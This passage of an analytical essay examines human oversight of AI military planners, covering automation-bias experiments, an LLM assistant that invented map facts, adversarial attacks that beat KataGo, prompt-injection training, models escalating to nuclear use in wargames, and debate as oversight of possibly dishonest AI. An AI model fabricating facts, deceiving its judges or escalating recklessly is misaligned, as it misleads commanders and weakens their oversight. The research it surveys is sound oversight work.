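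Participants in these experiments could have caught the machine's error by looking at one other instrument. To study what happens when checking is harder, Lyell and Coiera (2016), in *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and rated how much mental work it took to verify the automation in each task. They found automation bias even in people with a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the advice was hard to verify. Many researchers had believed that the bias appeared only when people were juggling several tasks. Judging a plan is more like diagnosis than like watching a gauge, so a commander may be prone to automation bias even when he has nothing else to do.

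Their review covered only tasks that participants could do by hand and advice that they could verify, so it did not cover forecasts that a commander cannot test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote another of its findings, that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The best tool in DASH-3 was right 97 percent of the time, and a planner that accurate gives its reviewers few reasons to stay alert.

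### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and her colleagues studied whether future officers rely on machine advice differently from other people. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had some university education. The civilians took the test in 2022, and the cadets took the same test in May 2025.

Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures without time pressure and learned whether they were right. In ten further rounds, they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. After giving a first answer, they usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, then kept or changed their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice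 was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all scored trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to a wrong answer, in a model of trials with wrong AI advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all scored trials | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

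The study's main figures for automation bias, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, understate how often wrong advice led people to switch answers. The counts suggest that the researchers included trials in which the AI was right, where there was no wrong advice to follow. The study's statistical model uses only 870 trials, all with wrong advice, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and participants' background in and beliefs about AI. It predicts that wrong advice would lead cadets to switch 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. These rates still leave out participants whose first answer was already wrong, because they could agree with the AI's mistake without switching.

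The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. By chance, the AI would have been right in about half of the 516 cadet trials, or 258. Cadets kept their first answer in 229 trials with correct advice, which would be nearly nine in ten. They probably did not reject correct advice that often, because most had presumably already chosen the right answer, given their practice scores. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The similar totals of 44 and 45 percent are therefore weak evidence that cadets and civilians were equally averse to good advice.

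The researchers scored only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the advice by looking. The 8.3 percent therefore describes cadets who could have checked the AI's advice against a picture and a guide in a few seconds. It is weak evidence of how often commanders would accept a wrong forecast, and they may do so far more often than the cadets did.

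Many of the civilians may not have been able to use the guide. Their practice score was 52 percent, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. Some of the gap between cadets and civilians could therefore reflect skill at recognising aircraft rather than a better attitude to AI. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill.

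Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' results, although they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were more likely than the civilians to be men and to have studied technical subjects. They also took the test three years later, after language models had become widely familiar. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the opposite was true of the civilians. Students were not randomly assigned to West Point, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of its training.

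The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and 4.6 percent when told testing was still under way. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The description gave no indication of whether the advice was right, because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random in both cases. But giving more weight to a tested adviser would help an officer who had honest test results for a machine planner.

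### Explanations and stated confidence

Zhang and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and report that having the machine explain its advice has mixed results and can induce blind trust, even among experts. Often people do not think hard about the explanation, and its presence alone makes the advice look better supported. In one experiment Zhang and colleagues cite, making explanations interactive did not reduce overreliance.

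Explanations can help if they make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes, where a highlighted path can let a person confirm a solution without solving the maze. A planner could similarly make a fuel estimate easier to check by listing each leg, its distance and the consumption rate, but no such list would let a commander confirm a forecast of the enemy's decisions.

Stated confidence has a better record, with several experiments finding that people relied on AI more appropriately when they could see how confident it was. This works only if the figures are well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the forecasts marked 90 percent come true. Zhang and colleagues warn that models can be wrong with high confidence. A headquarters could check calibration by comparing a planner's fuel or travel-time forecasts with results every day, but it might fight only one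 campaign against a particular enemy, which is too few to check forecasts about the campaign as a whole.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Experimenters have also tried withholding the machine's recommendation until people commit to an answer. This reduces overreliance, and delaying the advice can too. People dislike both methods, partly because they get no help while they are working. The West Point experiment used the first method, so the civilians' rate was 18.2 percent even though they had given their own answers before receiving advice.

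Zhang and colleagues also tried a gentler form of advice. One group of eight pilots received continuous hints about nearby airports during normal flight, such as a warning about a wet runway, but no recommendations. Another eight received the same kind of hints, then recommendations once an emergency began. When a passenger fell seriously ill, six of the eight pilots who received both used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind. In the Hanover scenario, three of these eight chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with six in the group that received only recommendations. That difference is encouraging, but it could easily be due to chance.

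The preparation also helped less when the pilots faced an emergency they had not expected. Most had prepared to land quickly, but in the Hanover scenario they had plenty of time and needed an airport convenient for the original destination. A military staff that prepares for an attack from the north may likewise find its preparation less useful if the attack comes by sea.

In a headquarters, a few officers could outline their own course of action before anyone reads the machine's plan. Their outline would not need to be complete or better than the machine's. If it sends the tanks over one bridge and the machine's plan uses another, the staff knows which assumption to examine. This would take perhaps an hour, and it would also ease Bainbridge's worry about lost skills.

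### Tools that criticise and tools that point

In a critiquing system, the person proposes a solution and the computer looks for faults in it, which reverses the usual roles. Researchers at Ohio State University tested one with medical technologists, who had to identify antibodies in blood. Those who used it misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases than those who did not. They also showed a trend towards better performance on a case that the system's knowledge did not fully cover, where a system that recommends its own answer could easily have misled them.

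This probably worked because the technologists had already examined the evidence before they saw the criticism. Similarly, an officer who has written a river-crossing plan knows why he chose a particular bridge and can tell whether an objection to it misses the point. But because people do the planning, this approach loses much of the speed that makes machine planning attractive. It suits a campaign plan that a team may spend weeks on better than an air tasking that must be ready in minutes.

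Other tools direct a person's attention without offering an answer. Zhang and colleagues describe software that shows pathologists the parts of an image that might contain a tumour, but not its estimate of how likely a tumour is. The designers set it to flag too much rather than too little, so a pathologist who finds nothing in the flagged areas can be fairly sure that the rest is clear. A redesigned tool for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests laboratory tests that would reduce doctors' uncertainty about a patient. A planning tool could likewise identify which scouting report would most help a commander choose between two crossings.

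Even flags can mislead people. The software in Zhang's experiment marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's, although the pilots considered such runways safe. One pilot said the red made him look more at Hanover even though he knew the conditions at Berlin were fine. Four of the eight pilots who saw hints but no recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic. A designer who decides what to colour red therefore influences the decision, even if the software recommends nothing.

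### What training can change

Training seems to help people resist bad automated advice more than it helps them notice problems the automation fails to flag. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, taught some participants about automation bias before a simulated flight. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Crews of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, which suggests that requiring a second person to sign off may not solve the problem.

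Seeing an aid fail may make people check it more carefully than being told that it can. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some trainees see the aid fail during practice. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though not enough to remove the risk of accepting a wrong one. The result fits Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate automation.

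An army could plant faulty plans among the sound ones in its exercises. Some should contain a false fact, such as the wrong weight limit for a bridge, and others should leave something out, such as a second enemy reserve. Instructors could count how many faulty plans of each kind an officer catches and how many sound plans he rejects. This would not work as well for forecasts or priorities, where people may disagree about what counts as an error. But an army that wants commanders to approve each plan ought to know at least how often they catch the errors that everyone agrees on.

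### A language-model assistant under pressure

The advice in the experiments on flight planning and aircraft recognition was short, but language models produce text, and reading it takes attention away from other work. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) measured this with an eye tracker in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*. Most of them worked for CAE, a simulation company, and one for Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory.

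Participants guarded a sensitive site in a simulation, using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle to investigate and resolve threats such as intruders. One OpenAI model drafted an overall plan, another turned it into next steps as events unfolded, and a third answered typed questions. Each participant worked with and without this assistant, facing either five threats in sequence or 14 that could overlap.

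When there were 14 threats, participants investigated 83.6 percent of them without the assistant and 67.1 percent with it, a difference of about two threats. They resolved about 42 percent either way. With the assistant, they spent roughly a fifth of their time looking at its window and about a quarter less time watching the simulation. They rarely questioned the advice, asking about one substantial question per session on average.

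Most of the suggestions looked credible to the researchers, but the assistant also made things up, such as placing the main entrance on the north side, where the map showed water, and listing additional armed units as available when there was only one. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they would not necessarily require less reading, and a more fluent assistant might attract even more attention.

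The ten participants were CAE employees with no military experience, and they had to learn both the simulation and the assistant. Officers might have ignored the text when they were busy, or known which parts to read. The assistant also had no data on unit positions, so it could not identify which unit was closest to a threat. The researchers did not test whether anyone could tell a good plan from a bad one. Their results matter mainly for a tactical headquarters, where reviewing a plan takes attention away from watching the battle.

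Airline dispatchers who used an AI route planner in real operations were willing to reject its suggestions. During a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in 2020, they accepted 32 percent of the suggestions from the program, Flyways, according to Aerospace America. The airline then bought a licence, so it evidently still found the program useful. The acceptance rate does not show whether the dispatchers rejected the right suggestions, and a dispatcher who rejects one usually still has a workable route.

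### How many vetoes are right

Suppose a machine produces 1,000 plans, 30 of them bad, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of the bad plans but wrongly rejects 10 percent of the good ones. He rejects 24 bad plans and 97 good ones. Only about one in five of his 121 rejections is correct, even though he judges at least 80 percent of each kind of plan correctly.

His review can still be worthwhile if bad plans are harmful enough. Let *B* be the harm from carrying out a bad plan and *G* the harm from rejecting a good one, including the delay and any weakness in its replacement. The review prevents harm of 24*B* and causes harm of 97*G*, so it is worthwhile only if *B* is more than about four times *G*. More generally, if a share *b* of plans are bad, and the reviewer rejects a share *c* of the bad plans and a share *f* of the good ones, then *B*/*G* must exceed *f*(1 − *b*)/(*cb*).

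| Bad plans per 1,000 | Share of bad plans caught | Share of good plans rejected | Share of vetoes that are right | How many times worse a bad plan must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 10% | 20% | 4 |
| 30 | 60% | 10% | 16% | 5.4 |
| 30 | 25% | 10% | 7% | 13 |
| 3 | 80% | 10% | 2% | 42 |
| 30 | 80% | 2.5% | 50% | 1 |

The 60 percent is the share of pilots with automatic suggestions who avoided the route between the storms, and the 25 percent is the share with recommendations who avoided Hanover. Those groups had ten and eight members, so the rates are rough. The row with three bad plans shows that a better planner makes the reviewer's job harder, because almost all of his vetoes will be mistakes unless he also becomes more selective.

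Four times is a low bar if a bad plan could lose a battalion and replacing a good one takes ten minutes, but a high bar if the enemy will be gone in ten minutes or the replacement comes from a tired staff whose own plans fail half the time. The commander should therefore set the standard for a veto according to the stakes. He might reject a plan to strike a building near a school on a slight suspicion, but want strong evidence before rejecting a supply schedule.

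He can also treat a doubt as a reason to gather evidence before deciding on a veto. Suppose the reviewer's 121 doubtful plans go to a second check with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of his. It would correctly reject about 19 of the 24 bad plans and wrongly reject about 10 of the 97 good ones. Roughly two in three of the final vetoes would be right, but eleven bad plans would get through instead of six. The second check would need independent evidence, such as an engineer's visit to the bridge.

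## Whether testing a planner can replace checking its plans

If most vetoes of a good planner's work are mistakes, an armed force may do better to approve the planner in advance and stop asking commanders to judge every plan. The US Navy has worked this way in air defence for decades.

### How a captain sets limits for Aegis

The Aegis combat system tracks aircraft and missiles around a warship and guides the ship's own missiles. The captain's doctrine statements are preset rules for what Aegis does automatically, and they cover more than firing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe five kinds of doctrine statement in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

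| Doctrine | What Aegis does automatically | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Queries aircraft in a chosen area to see if they are friendly | The crew |
| Identification | Labels an object friendly, unknown or hostile from its location, speed, course and IFF reply | The crew |
| Drop-Track | Removes objects that fit set criteria for false ones, such as weather clutter | The crew |
| Auto SM | Picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew | The crew |
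| Auto-Special | Fires at threats that fit set criteria | Aegis, unless the crew stops it |

A captain might let Aegis query every aircraft within 50 miles but fire without approval only at objects that fly faster than any airliner and come from the enemy's coast. His crew can measure speed and direction, and he can set the limits when he has time to think instead of in the last minute before a missile arrives.

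A commander needs to know where the system performs badly before he can choose sensible limits. A Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires manuals to describe a combat system's capabilities and limitations in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation, partly to help officers write doctrine. In *Battle Orders*, a training presentation archived by FAS, Navy instructors advise captains to write down engagement criteria and planned responses beforehand, and to state how much freedom the officer on watch has to release weapons.

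Even a well-informed captain can't foresee the conditions on the day. An article from CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank, plots how far away an Aegis radar began tracking targets in 20 live-fire exercises. Differences in temperature, humidity, wind and sea state could change that distance by a factor of three or four. A rule that gives the crew ample warning in some conditions may therefore give them as little as a quarter of that warning in others.

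The Army's Patriot has functions comparable to those of Aegis, but the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default. The Navy has several qualified sailors help identify an object even when Aegis could do it alone. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute the contrast mainly to the two organisations' habits. Hawley also blames Patriot's design. He describes automatic mode as "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" that gives operators few chances to influence how the software conducts an engagement. A crew that distrusted one part of the mode could do little except switch the whole mode off.

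This contrast is weak evidence that the Navy's method is safer. Crews of both systems have shot down aircraft by mistake, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot batteries in 2003, and the cases are too few and too different to compare rates. Aegis does show that a commander can delegate part of a decision and keep the rest.

### Writing limits for a planner

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's scale of automation. At the middle levels of the scale, a computer acts only if the operator approves, acts unless the operator objects within a set time, or acts and then informs the operator. A headquarters could assign each kind of step in a plan to one of these levels. It might let a planner reroute fuel trucks and report afterwards, move a reconnaissance drone unless an officer objects within ten minutes, and send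 troops over a border only after the commander agrees.

It would also need to limit the planner's objectives, forces and area. Before a river crossing, for example, a commander might let the planner bring supplies to the near bank by dawn. The planner could use one transport company and no artillery, and only between the depot and the last ridge before the river. It could order only steps that the staff could undo within two hours. Its authority would end at dawn, or earlier if it lost contact with headquarters.

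The limit on irreversible steps would do the most to contain mistakes. Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the damage an autonomous system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long a person needs to correct it. If the staff can recall the trucks in an hour, a bad order wastes about an hour. But if the enemy has already spotted bridging equipment near the river, he may move his artillery, and recalling the trucks will not restore the surprise.

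Limits on single steps may also fail to restrict their combined effect. A planner with permission to move any unit ten kilometres could move forty units towards a border, and the neighbouring country would see a mobilisation that no one had approved. The commander would therefore have to limit the total as well. Aegis rules largely avoid this problem because they apply to one object at a time.

Some conditions are hard to specify. Aegis can measure an object's speed, but whether an enemy battalion is "withdrawing" is a matter of interpretation. If the commander permits a pursuit when the enemy withdraws, and the planner judges whether the enemy is withdrawing, the planner partly decides what it is authorized to do.

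The Aegis comparison has another weakness. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that current AI systems fail very differently from older, rule-based ones. The newer systems' reasoning is opaque, they become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, and an enemy can deliberately deceive them. A headquarters could partly compensate by enforcing the limits with separate, ordinary software. A simple program can block an order to any unit not on the permitted list, whatever reasons the planner gives.

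### What a clean record proves

How much authority a planner deserves depends on how often it fails. Suppose that it has completed *n* trials without a failure, that the trials were independent, and that it fails with the same unknown probability *p* each time. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

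(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a planner passes every trial, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about three divided by the number of trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 trials without a failure, the planner could still plausibly fail one time in ten. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. If the planner fails once, the testers need about 470 trials in total to support the 1 percent figure.

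The same arithmetic explains why rare failures happen in wars. Scharre notes that the Army sent sixty Patriot batteries to Iraq in 2003, which could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A system that wrongly fires in one encounter out of a million has a 95 percent chance of doing so at least once in three million encounters.

Three hundred trials is a modest number for routine work. A headquarters that lets a planner schedule 20 supply convoys a day would reach that number in 15 days, and it would know each evening which convoys had arrived. But a country that fought one campaign a year would need 300 years. After the 2026 Iran campaign, the United States could examine more than 13,000 struck targets but only one campaign plan.

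The trials also have to be independent, and many plans may provide only a few independent tests. In one DASH trial, for example, each vendor's roughly 6,000 solutions addressed only about 20 problems. If a planner fails on a particular kind of problem, such as one involving bad weather, those solutions might amount to only 20 independent tests. Even if every solution had been sound, the rule of three would then put the upper bound on the failure rate near 15 percent, not 0.05 percent.

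Testers must also notice the failures. Hawley reports anecdotes from the 1991 Gulf War in which Patriot, in automatic mode, misclassified friendly aircraft and nearly engaged them. Nobody was hurt, and the Army became more confident in the system. A planner could likewise build up a clean record if its bad assumptions happened not to affect the outcomes, so testers should examine near misses as well as outcomes.

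### Why simulations do not fill the gap

A simulator can produce 300 campaigns overnight, but its designer has to decide how the simulated enemy behaves, without an accurate model of people to work from. Suppose the designer assumes that the enemy retreats whenever it loses a second bridge. If a planner wins all 10,000 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03 percent, but only against enemies who behave that way. Another million wins would lower that bound without testing the assumption.

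Suppose the designer has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong about the bridge, and the plan fails if he is. The real risk of failure is then about 10 percent, more than 300 times the simulator's figure.

Testers can do better by varying the assumptions. They can make the simulated enemy stubborn in some runs and reckless in others, use simulators from rival teams, or have experienced officers play the enemy and reward them for beating the planner's plans. They can also check the physical parts of a simulation against exercises. For example, a navy can measure radar ranges in different weather and put that variation into its model. These methods help most with situations that someone thought to include.

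CSET suggests that traditional intelligence methods can be more valuable than AI predictions about war because they draw on a richer understanding of the context. An analyst who knows why a general held a lost position last year may have better evidence about the second bridge than any number of simulated battles would provide.

### An opponent who looks for weaknesses

An enemy will look for the cases in which the planner fails, so the cases it faces in war will not resemble a random sample of test cases. Researchers showed how much this can matter in the board game Go, where programs had far surpassed human players.

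In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could see how KataGo would respond to any position, but not KataGo's internal settings. It was trained with less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

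Most amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, apparently because KataGo didn't detect the danger. Searching more positions didn't solve the problem, since KataGo still lost 72 percent of games when it searched ten million positions before each move. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

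If KataGo had first won 1,000 games in a row against professionals, the rule of three would have put its chance of losing to such players below 0.3 percent. That figure would have been correct, but it would not have helped predict KataGo's results against the adversary.

KataGo's developer and other researchers then tried to remove the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

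- KataGo's developer added examples of the trick to its training. The program learned to beat the original adversary, but a newly trained one won 56 percent of games with a larger ring.
- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The defender learned to beat every earlier attacker, but the last one still won 42 percent.
- They built a Go program around a different kind of neural network, in case the old design was to blame. An adapted attacker won 78 percent.

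In each case the defending program searched 65,536 positions per move. To a person, the new attacks differed only slightly from the old one and were no harder to counter. The defences helped somewhat, since attacks generally required more resources. A separate attacker trained against the nine-round defender won 81 percent of games when the defender searched 512 positions, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096.

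Later studies of other systems had mixed results. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested programs that had learned mostly small poker games by playing against themselves. Letting an opponent remove a few important options did far more damage than removing options at random, and further training did not help the programs recover. An enemy can likewise remove options by destroying a bridge or persuading an ally to close its airfields. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports more encouraging results from training language models against an attacker that kept inventing prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The models steadily improved at resisting attacks in tests kept separate from the training. But an attacker trained specifically against the finished model, like those that beat KataGo, would be a harder test.

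An enemy at war usually has fewer chances to probe a planner than the KataGo attackers had, since they played an enormous number of games against a copy of their target. But if an American headquarters uses a planner built on a commercial model, the enemy may be able to query the same model as often as he likes and learn what misleads it. Scharre calls the exploitation of predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking". An armed force would have good reason to keep its planner's exact version and the limits on its authority secret. It could also pay its own attackers to look for weaknesses in each version before approving it.

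The KataGo example also gives some support for having commanders keep reading plans. An amateur who knows about the ring can see it forming while a much stronger program fails to detect it. A commander may similarly catch a gross blunder by a planner that is better than he is on average, if he knows what to look for. He is much less likely to notice a weakness that nobody has discovered yet.

### Language models in simulated crises

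Language models have less of a record in strategy than KataGo had in Go, but researchers have tested them in many invented crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early studies. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among fictional nations and found that most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern. A few games led to arms races and the use of nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario.

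In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the game replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

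No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when losing badly, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

Deadlines changed how often each model won. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games against the other two models but only a third of those with a time limit. GPT-5.2 lost all of its open-ended games but won three quarters of those with a time limit. Each rate comes from only four to eight games, so the exact figures mean little. But an army that tested the models only in open-ended crises would have chosen Claude, then seen it lose most games with a deadline. The rules of Payne's game also defined what counted as winning, and a model might compromise more readily if the rules rewarded compromise.

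Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, used a much larger sample but did not have the models play many turns. They wrote 151 nuclear policy scenarios, varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to eight models five times, with the possible answers in random order. In the escalation scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional or nuclear force, or to use either.

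The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers to these scenarios. Gemini was the most likely to choose no escalation, at 58 percent, and also the most likely to choose nuclear use, at 1.9 percent. A test that measured only average aggressiveness would miss that combination. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. That could be bias or a reasonable judgement about a weaker state's position, and the researchers say they can't tell the two apart with their design.

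All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Some inconsistency is harmless, since two options may be equally good. The researchers also used a setting that allows random variation. A headquarters could change that setting to reduce the variation, but the planner would then repeat one answer whether or not it was right. Testers should give a planner the same crisis many times, and a commander should ask for several runs before treating one recommendation as representative of the planner's output.

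These studies are weak evidence of how a military planner would perform. The models answered as general-purpose advisers, without a staff, classified intelligence or special training, and companies have since released newer versions. The studies are better evidence about testing, because changing the deadline, country or wording changed the results. One study that Jensen and colleagues cite found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A planner's approval in one setting may therefore be little evidence of how it will perform in another, even if the two settings look almost the same to the person who signs the approval.

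### What would count as success

All this testing depends on someone being able to recognise a failure. In Go, the rules determine who won. At the tactical level, evaluators can count targets hit, convoys that arrived and plans that experts judged workable. But Jensen and colleagues did not grade their models' answers as right or wrong, because no one had correct answers to compare them with.

It is hard to attribute a real campaign's outcome to its plan, because nobody can rerun the war with a different one. Imagine that a navy attacks coastal missile sites to reopen a strait, and merchant ships return within a month. The plan may have worked, or the enemy may have backed down because of sanctions or because a rival faction took power. The assessment also depends on when it is made. If the attack leads the enemy to build a nuclear weapon two years later, an evaluator who called the plan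 a success after the first month might then call it a disaster.

They might also disagree about the aim. If the government wanted to reassure its allies more than to move cargo, the number of ships in the strait is the wrong measure. Historians still argue about whether well-documented wars achieved their purposes, so an AI laboratory is unlikely to get undisputed labels from military history.

Easy measures, such as viability scores and the number of targets struck, can do harm if they replace one that is harder to obtain, as the count of enemy dead did in Vietnam. A company whose contract depends on these easy measures will train its planner to produce viable plans that strike many targets. The planner might then become worse at recommending that the commander strike nothing and wait.

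Evaluators can still check a campaign planner's calibration on smaller forecasts, such as whether the enemy will move its reserves by Thursday. If the planner does badly at this, commanders have little reason to give it authority over a campaign. Good results show that it can predict the enemy's next moves, which is useful but doesn't show that it can win the war.

### Generals have thin records too

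Supporters of advance approval can reply that no human strategist would pass these tests either. A general who has won both of his campaigns has only two trials, both without a failure, and the exact form of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 78 percent on his failure rate. His wins may owe much to luck or a weak opponent, and many generals take command in war with no such record. It seems inconsistent for an army to trust these generals with a campaign but demand 300 victories from a machine.

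The reply is right that people often hold planners and generals to different standards. Testers can also give a planner the same crisis a thousand times, changing one fact at a time to see which facts alter its advice, much as Jensen and colleagues did. They could not do this with a general, who would remember the previous runs.

But armies rarely trust a general on his record alone. They have watched him for thirty years, in posts where he had to explain his decisions to people who knew the work. His superiors set his objectives, his staff argue with him, and the government can dismiss him during a campaign. The comparison therefore supports giving a planner limited authority that people can withdraw, based on modest evidence, but not giving it more freedom than a general has.

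A fault in a planner is more dangerous than a fault in a general's judgment because many headquarters can use copies of the same planner. A general's blind spot affects his own command, but an enemy who finds a fault in a planner used by thirty headquarters can exploit it against all thirty. Scharre raises the same concern about autonomous weapons, which could fail in large numbers at once if they share a flaw. An army could reduce the risk by using different planners in different headquarters, but it would have to test each one separately. If all thirty headquarters used the same version and the army withdrew it as faulty, they would all need people who could still plan by hand.

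## Whether a weaker judge can choose between stronger machine advisers

A commander will still have to judge some plans one at a time, because testing can reveal a good deal about a planner's routine work but little about a campaign that happens only once. Research on scalable oversight is relevant to whether other AI systems can help him do this, even when they know more than he does and may be mistaken or dishonest. Most of the experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can score the judge.

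### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game between two equally capable AI systems. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Developers train each system to win, which it can do only if the other loses.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a traveller deciding where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The traveller can check how long the service takes, although she might never have thought of the passport herself.

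Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent and an opponent needs to expose only one flaw in it. If so, a system trained to win debates will learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues say that researchers need to test the claim for each kind of question, and they give reasons to doubt it. People may believe whatever fits their existing views, and many judgements require weighing several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one.

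### Why a short debate could settle a long question

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which studies how much work different problems take. A judge who can do only quick, mechanical checks can answer easy questions on his own. If an adviser hands him a solution, he can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, such as a sudoku. If a second adviser can challenge the first, and the first can reply, he can settle harder questions still. Irving and colleagues showed that if both advisers argue perfectly and have enough rounds, such a judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it had to run for an impossibly long time.

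Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice states how many primes are below a billion, and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, Bob again picks a wrong count, and so on. After about 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does some additions and one test instead of a billion tests. If Alice's total was right, Bob has no wrong count to pick.

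The debate is short because the system challenging a claim chooses which part of it to dispute. But the debate has to end in something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. An engineer can inspect a bridge, but when two systems disagree about whether the enemy will pull back its artillery next week, the commander has nothing to inspect, and the debate may end with two plausible opinions.

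Chance causes another problem. Two debaters can settle how a long simulation ends by repeatedly halving the time span, as Alice and Bob halved the range of numbers, but only if each step follows with certainty from the one before. If luck plays a part, a dishonest debater can assume a little good luck at every step without any single step looking wrong. Yet ten independent events that each have a one-in-three chance would all happen only about once in 59,000 tries. A campaign plan could be far too optimistic in this way even if a commander would find any single phase reasonable.

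*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents new versions of debate that can handle AI systems with random behaviour. In the original argument for debate, the honest side might have to simulate an exponentially large number of steps, which no real computer could do. In the new versions, the honest side can win with a manageable number, even against a dishonest opponent that uses vastly more.

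### Splitting a question into parts

Another approach, decomposition, splits a hard task into parts that people can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how such a protocol would combine people's judgements of the easier parts into a judgement of the whole. In one version, amplification, a person breaks a question into smaller ones, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system on the combined answer so that it can help with harder questions next time.

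Decomposition requires someone to think of the right smaller questions. Irving and colleagues see debate as having an advantage here, because an opponent searches for the weak part. Decomposition can also lose the point of the original question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which dividing up the work helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions showed what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. A staff could similarly confirm every distance and fuel figure in a plan without asking whether the plan assumes a passive enemy.

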